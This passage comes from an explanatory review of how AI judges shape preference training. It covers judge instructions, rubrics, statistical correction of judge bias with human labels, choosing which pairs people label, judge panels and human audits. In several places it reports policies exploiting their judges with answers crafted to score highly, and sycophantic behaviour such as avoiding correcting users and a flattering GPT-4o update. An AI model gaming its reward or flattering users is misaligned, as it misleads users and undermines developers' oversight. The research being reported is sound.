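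With too much training, the AI-judged policy became harsh or added boilerplate, such as telling users they were "valid, valued, and cared for". Bai and colleagues rewrote some principles to discourage overreaction, and found that using all 16 judging principles worked better than using one. When the judge reasoned before answering, its probabilities were close to 0 or 1 and the policy's answers became more extreme, so they limited the probabilities to 40–60%, which helped. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a 60% preference implies a reward gap of 0.41, against 4.6 for a 99% preference. The limit therefore acts much like a larger $\beta$, and doesn't change which answer the judge prefers. The evidence that these changes helped is mostly the researchers' impression of the outputs.

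### One judge with three instructions

Guo and colleagues isolated the effect of the instructions. They trained three policies with online DPO on the helpfulness task, using the same starting model and the same judge. Only the description of what the judge should prefer changed:

| What the judge should prefer | Average answer length | Quality rated by people, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful answers | About 120 tokens | 4.08 |
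| Helpful and short answers | About 90 tokens | 3.72 |
| Helpful and very short answers | About 40 tokens | 3.26 |

This is causal evidence that the judge's stated preferences shape the policy. One model with three instructions produced three quite different policies, so no single end point represents "AI feedback".

The starting model scored 3.19 for quality, so asking for short answers kept 60% of the improvement and asking for very short ones kept 8%. Some of this loss may reflect the raters' preference for longer answers, a bias that Guo and colleagues acknowledge.

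Length is an easy test because the judge can detect it and the experimenters knew what they wanted to change. Developers can't write an instruction against a bias they haven't noticed, and even a specific warning can fail, as it did when Liu, Yu and colleagues warned gpt-oss-120b about answers crafted to earn a high score.

### Rubrics

Developers can also write a rubric for each prompt, which is a list of criteria for judging answers, often with a weight for each criterion. Lambert says rubrics spread in late 2024 and 2025, as developers looked for ways to use reinforcement learning on questions whose answers a program can't check. Training with rubrics has improved scientific reasoning and factuality.

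A language model usually writes the rubric. Under one template for science questions that Lambert reproduces, the model writes 7 to 20 criteria based on a reference answer. It gives essential facts weights of up to 5 and common mistakes weights of −1 or −2.

Another example rubric is for a prompt asking a museum curator to suggest five obscure artefacts. Some of its ten criteria leave the judge little discretion, such as whether the answer lists exactly five artefacts. But it also lists "a sense of intrigue and mystery" as a hard rule, so the judge has to decide what counts as intriguing.

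Such matters of taste become more important as training continues. Once nearly every answer lists five artefacts, that criterion adds the same amount to every reward and no longer affects the policy. Differences in reward then come from criteria that some answers still fail, which probably include the subjective ones. Rubrics can also introduce biases, as when Claude's criteria for social harmony rewarded answers that avoided correcting users. In the experiment by Liu, Yu and colleagues, a judge with detailed marking criteria could still be exploited.

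Developers can train a judge to follow rubrics more closely. In *FairJudge*, Yang, Feng and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter judge to apply the rubric it is given, to ignore the order, length and formatting of answers, and to give consistent verdicts whether it scores answers singly or in pairs. Its agreement with human labels on one test rose from 69.6% to 76.8%. Agreement still reached 75.7% without the stage aimed at order, length and formatting, so most of the gain came from the rest of the training. They did not train a policy with this judge, so its effect on where preference training ends up is unknown.

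### Estimating the bias from a small human sample

Adding a few human labels to a large AI-labelled dataset does little to remove the AI judge's bias. In the earlier example with answers A and B, people pick A 55% of the time and the strongly biased judge picks it 45% of the time. If a tenth of the labels come from people, A wins 46% of comparisons. At $\beta = 0.1$, the policy then writes B 83% of the time instead of 88%. Lee and colleagues likewise found that mixing human and AI labels gave no gain over human labels alone.

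The human labels are more useful for measuring the judge's error. If people and the judge label the same sample of pairs, comparing their labels shows that the judge picks A 10 percentage points too rarely. Adding those 10 points to the judge's rate on the full dataset gives 55%, and the policy then writes A 88% of the time, as it would with human labels.

Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, apply this idea to the DPO loss. Let $\ell$ be the loss on one pair, $\hat z$ the AI label and $z$ the human label. With $N$ pairs labelled by the judge and $n$ pairs labelled by both, the corrected loss is

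$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i \,\in\, \text{AI}} \ell(\hat z_i)\;-\;\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i \,\in\, \text{both}} w_i\,\big[\ell(\hat z_i)-\ell(z_i)\big]$$

The weight $w_i$ adjusts for differences between the models that wrote the two sets of answers, and equals 1 if the same model wrote both. The bracket is zero when the labels agree. When they disagree, it equals $\beta\,[s(y_h) - s(y_a)]$, where $y_h$ is the person's choice, $y_a$ is the judge's, and $s$ is the log-probability change from the DPO loss. Subtracting this term pushes the policy toward the person's choice. In ordinary DPO the push fades as the policy learns a pair, but this push stays constant, so a policy that can memorise individual pairs may overshoot.

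The number of human labels this correction saves depends on how often the judge agrees with people. When the win rate being estimated is near 50%, a single human label has a variance of about 0.25. The difference between the AI and human labels on one pair has a variance equal to the disagreement rate minus the square of the average bias. At 75% agreement, which is close to what many judges achieve, that variance is also about 0.25, so the correction is as noisy as an estimate from the human labels alone and saves no human labels. At 85% agreement, it saves about 40% of them. Giving the AI labels half weight would save a quarter of the human labels at 75% agreement.

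Xia and colleagues tested the corrected loss on the Reddit summaries and Anthropic dialogues used in many of the earlier experiments. They simulated an AI judge by flipping 40% of the human labels at random, and kept the true labels for a fifth of the pairs. In a third test, a small Qwen model played the judge and a larger one played the human raters:

| Task | Starting model | Ordinary DPO on mixed labels | Corrected DPO | DPO on all true labels |
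|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, random flips | 48% | 65% | 79% | 80% |
| Dialogue, random flips | 44% | 55% | 67% | 68% |
| Dialogue, small model as judge | 48% | 72% | 79% | 84% |

These are win rates according to AI evaluators. The first two rows test random noise rather than bias. The correction may have helped there mostly by restoring the size of the reward gaps, which a smaller $\beta$ would also do. The third row uses labels from a small model, whose mistakes are more likely to be systematic. There the correction closed about 60% of the gap between ordinary DPO and training on all true labels, compared with 90% in the first row. No run trained only on the fifth of the pairs that had true labels, so the experiment doesn't show how much the AI labels contributed.

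### Why a correction can fail later in training

A correction estimated on one set of answers may not suit the answers the policy writes later. In *Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges*, Du, Zhang and colleagues (2026) derive how this happens when someone selects new pairs for labelling. The same calculation applies when training changes the policy's answers.

For each pair, let $\delta$ be the judge's probability of preferring the first answer minus people's, and let $X$ be the difference between the answers in some trait, such as length. The average of $\delta X$, written $m$, measures how far the judge's errors favour that trait. If $\omega$ is how many times as common a pair is in the new set as in the old one, then

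$$m_{\text{new}} = m_{\text{old}} + \mathbb{E}_{\text{old}}\big[(\omega - 1)\,\delta X\big]$$

Suppose a judge favours longer answers 10 percentage points more than people do when the extra length is examples, and 10 points less when it is caveats. If each kind makes up half of the human-labelled sample, the errors cancel and the judge appears to have no length bias, so the correction for length is zero. The policy then adds more examples during training, until they account for 90% of the differences in length. The judge now favours longer answers 8 points more than people do, but the correction is still zero. Between otherwise equal answers, 8 points corresponds to a reward gap of 0.32, which multiplies the policy's odds of giving the longer answer at the end point by about 25 when $\beta = 0.1$.

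The weights $w_i$ can in principle adjust for such changes, but they become unstable with long answers. If the current policy gives every token of a 100-token answer 5% more probability than the model that generated the sample did, the whole answer is 131 times as likely. A pair of such answers gets a weight of about 17,000, so a few pairs can determine the whole correction. Capping the weights prevents this but leaves some of the bias. Weighting cannot correct for kinds of answer missing from the sample, and Liu, Shi and Sun note that an optimised policy may favour answers that were rare or absent in its preference data.

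Xia and colleagues also tested an online method that caps the weights and re-estimates the bias as the policy changes. On summaries and dialogue, it closed only 21–41% of the gap between uncorrected training and training on all true labels when the models answered with little randomness. The online method uses a different loss from the offline version, so the changing policy may not explain the smaller gain. Language models again took the place of human raters.

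The simplest remedy is to collect new human labels on the current policy's answers in each round, which keeps every weight close to 1. A thousand labels per round would cost $1,000 to $10,000 at the prices Lambert gives.

### Choosing which pairs people label

Human labels are more useful when people label the pairs the judge is most likely to get wrong. Lambert describes work in which the best results on a broad set of tests came from sending difficult pairs to people and the rest to an AI judge.

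Xu and colleagues find such pairs without knowing the human labels. An AI judge labels every pair, and a reward model is trained on those labels. They then rank the pairs by how strongly the reward model agrees with the judge's label. Strong agreement suggests that the label fits the general pattern and is probably right. At the bottom of the ranking, the reward model contradicts the judge's label, even though it was trained on it. The method automatically flips the labels with the strongest contradictions, sends the next ones to people, and repeats the process with a new reward model. With 6–7% of the usual human labels, it matched full human labelling, and policies trained on the resulting data did better than policies trained on human labels alone.

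This method should be better at finding occasional mistakes than consistent biases. If a judge always prefers flattering answers, the reward model will learn to score them higher too, so the two will agree about those pairs and people won't see them. Xu and colleagues do have people check some pairs with the strongest agreement, but the check covers less than 0.1% of the data and is meant to catch major misunderstandings.

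Du and colleagues choose which pairs to send to the judge and combine its labels with a small sample of human labels. Suppose both people and the judge like long answers, but the judge likes them more. If two answers differ only in length, the judge's verdict is weak evidence of what people prefer, because it could reflect either the shared preference or the judge's extra liking for length. Du and colleagues look for pairs that separate the two, and prioritize the errors that would most change the final policy.

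They tested it on Chatbot Arena votes with 17 judges. Compared with a similar method that ignored the judge's bias when choosing pairs, it reduced the estimated loss from using the wrong policy by 29%. The study trained no language model, so this figure is a calculation from fitted rewards. The method predicted human votes with 58.27% accuracy, against 58.21% for the method that ignored bias and 58.22% for pairs chosen at random. It relied on 8,575 earlier pairs with both human and AI labels to learn how each judge deviates from people. In simulations with too few such pairs, it did worse than the method that ignored bias.

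People's labels can also go into the judge's prompt. In *PrivacyAlign* (2026), two to six people compare a pair of reference answers to each training prompt, mark whether either leaks sensitive information or omits something needed, and explain their choice. The judge is given these comments whenever it compares new answers to the same training prompt. The comments are specific to that prompt, but they may not cover faults that appear only in the new answers.

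### Panels of judges

Averaging several judges reduces errors that are specific to one of them. Liu, Shi and Sun describe the same approach for reward models, along with a version that lowers an answer's reward when the estimate is uncertain. If uncertainty is measured by how much the judges disagree, this version penalizes an answer that only one judge overrates, but not one that they all overrate.

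Shared errors are common. The agreement rates that Wedgwood and colleagues found imply that their three judges gave the same verdict on about 73% of pairs, where a majority vote changes nothing. The rates also imply that all three judges went against the human choice on at least 12% of pairs, compared with about 3% if their errors had been independent. Some of those human choices may have been careless, but a panel of similar judges would still leave much of the bias in place and would apply it more consistently than a single judge does.

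Judges with different tools may make more varied errors. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) used models from nine developers to label preference data, and some of these models could search the web. A judge with web access can check links, for example.

### Human audits

Developers can also keep the judge unchanged and have people compare the policy's checkpoints at intervals. If people start to prefer an earlier checkpoint while the judge's scores keep rising, training has probably gone too far. Detecting that people prefer the new checkpoint only 45% of the time takes about 780 comparisons, which would cost $780 to $7,800.

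A single early audit is not enough, because the policy may start exploiting the judge later, as probably happened in the experiment by Liu, Yu and colleagues. Audits also miss faults that raters don't notice or don't mind, as happened in OpenAI's user trial before the sycophantic GPT-4o update. Measuring specific traits, such as length, flattery and unprompted refusals, would show gradual drift that overall preferences might not show.

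### What developers do now

Published methods usually combine written principles, AI labels and human labels. Lambert, in the September 2026 edition of the textbook, reports that Anthropic still uses Constitutional AI and has updated the constitution for its Claude models. Anthropic has also experimented with principles written by the public. OpenAI publishes a Model Spec describing how its models should behave, and has trained its reasoning models to refer to written safety policies. Its training also draws on users' ratings, according to its account of the GPT-4o update.

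NVIDIA is the clearest example of a developer that still buys human preference data. According to Lambert, it combines human comparisons from the data company Scale AI with AI feedback, in work including its Nemotron Nano 3 model. *Skywork-Reward-V2* also used both. Its AI judges received nearly the same guidelines as the human annotators, along with up to eight labelled examples from a trusted set.

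Outsiders can rarely tell from such documents how much each source of labels affects the final model. Lambert describes the industry's best practices as opaque, but says companies often see human data as a major technical advantage. He advises newcomers to start with AI feedback and expects larger operations to add human data eventually. One possible reason is that human data gives finer control over how a product behaves, though Lambert notes that this has not been studied.
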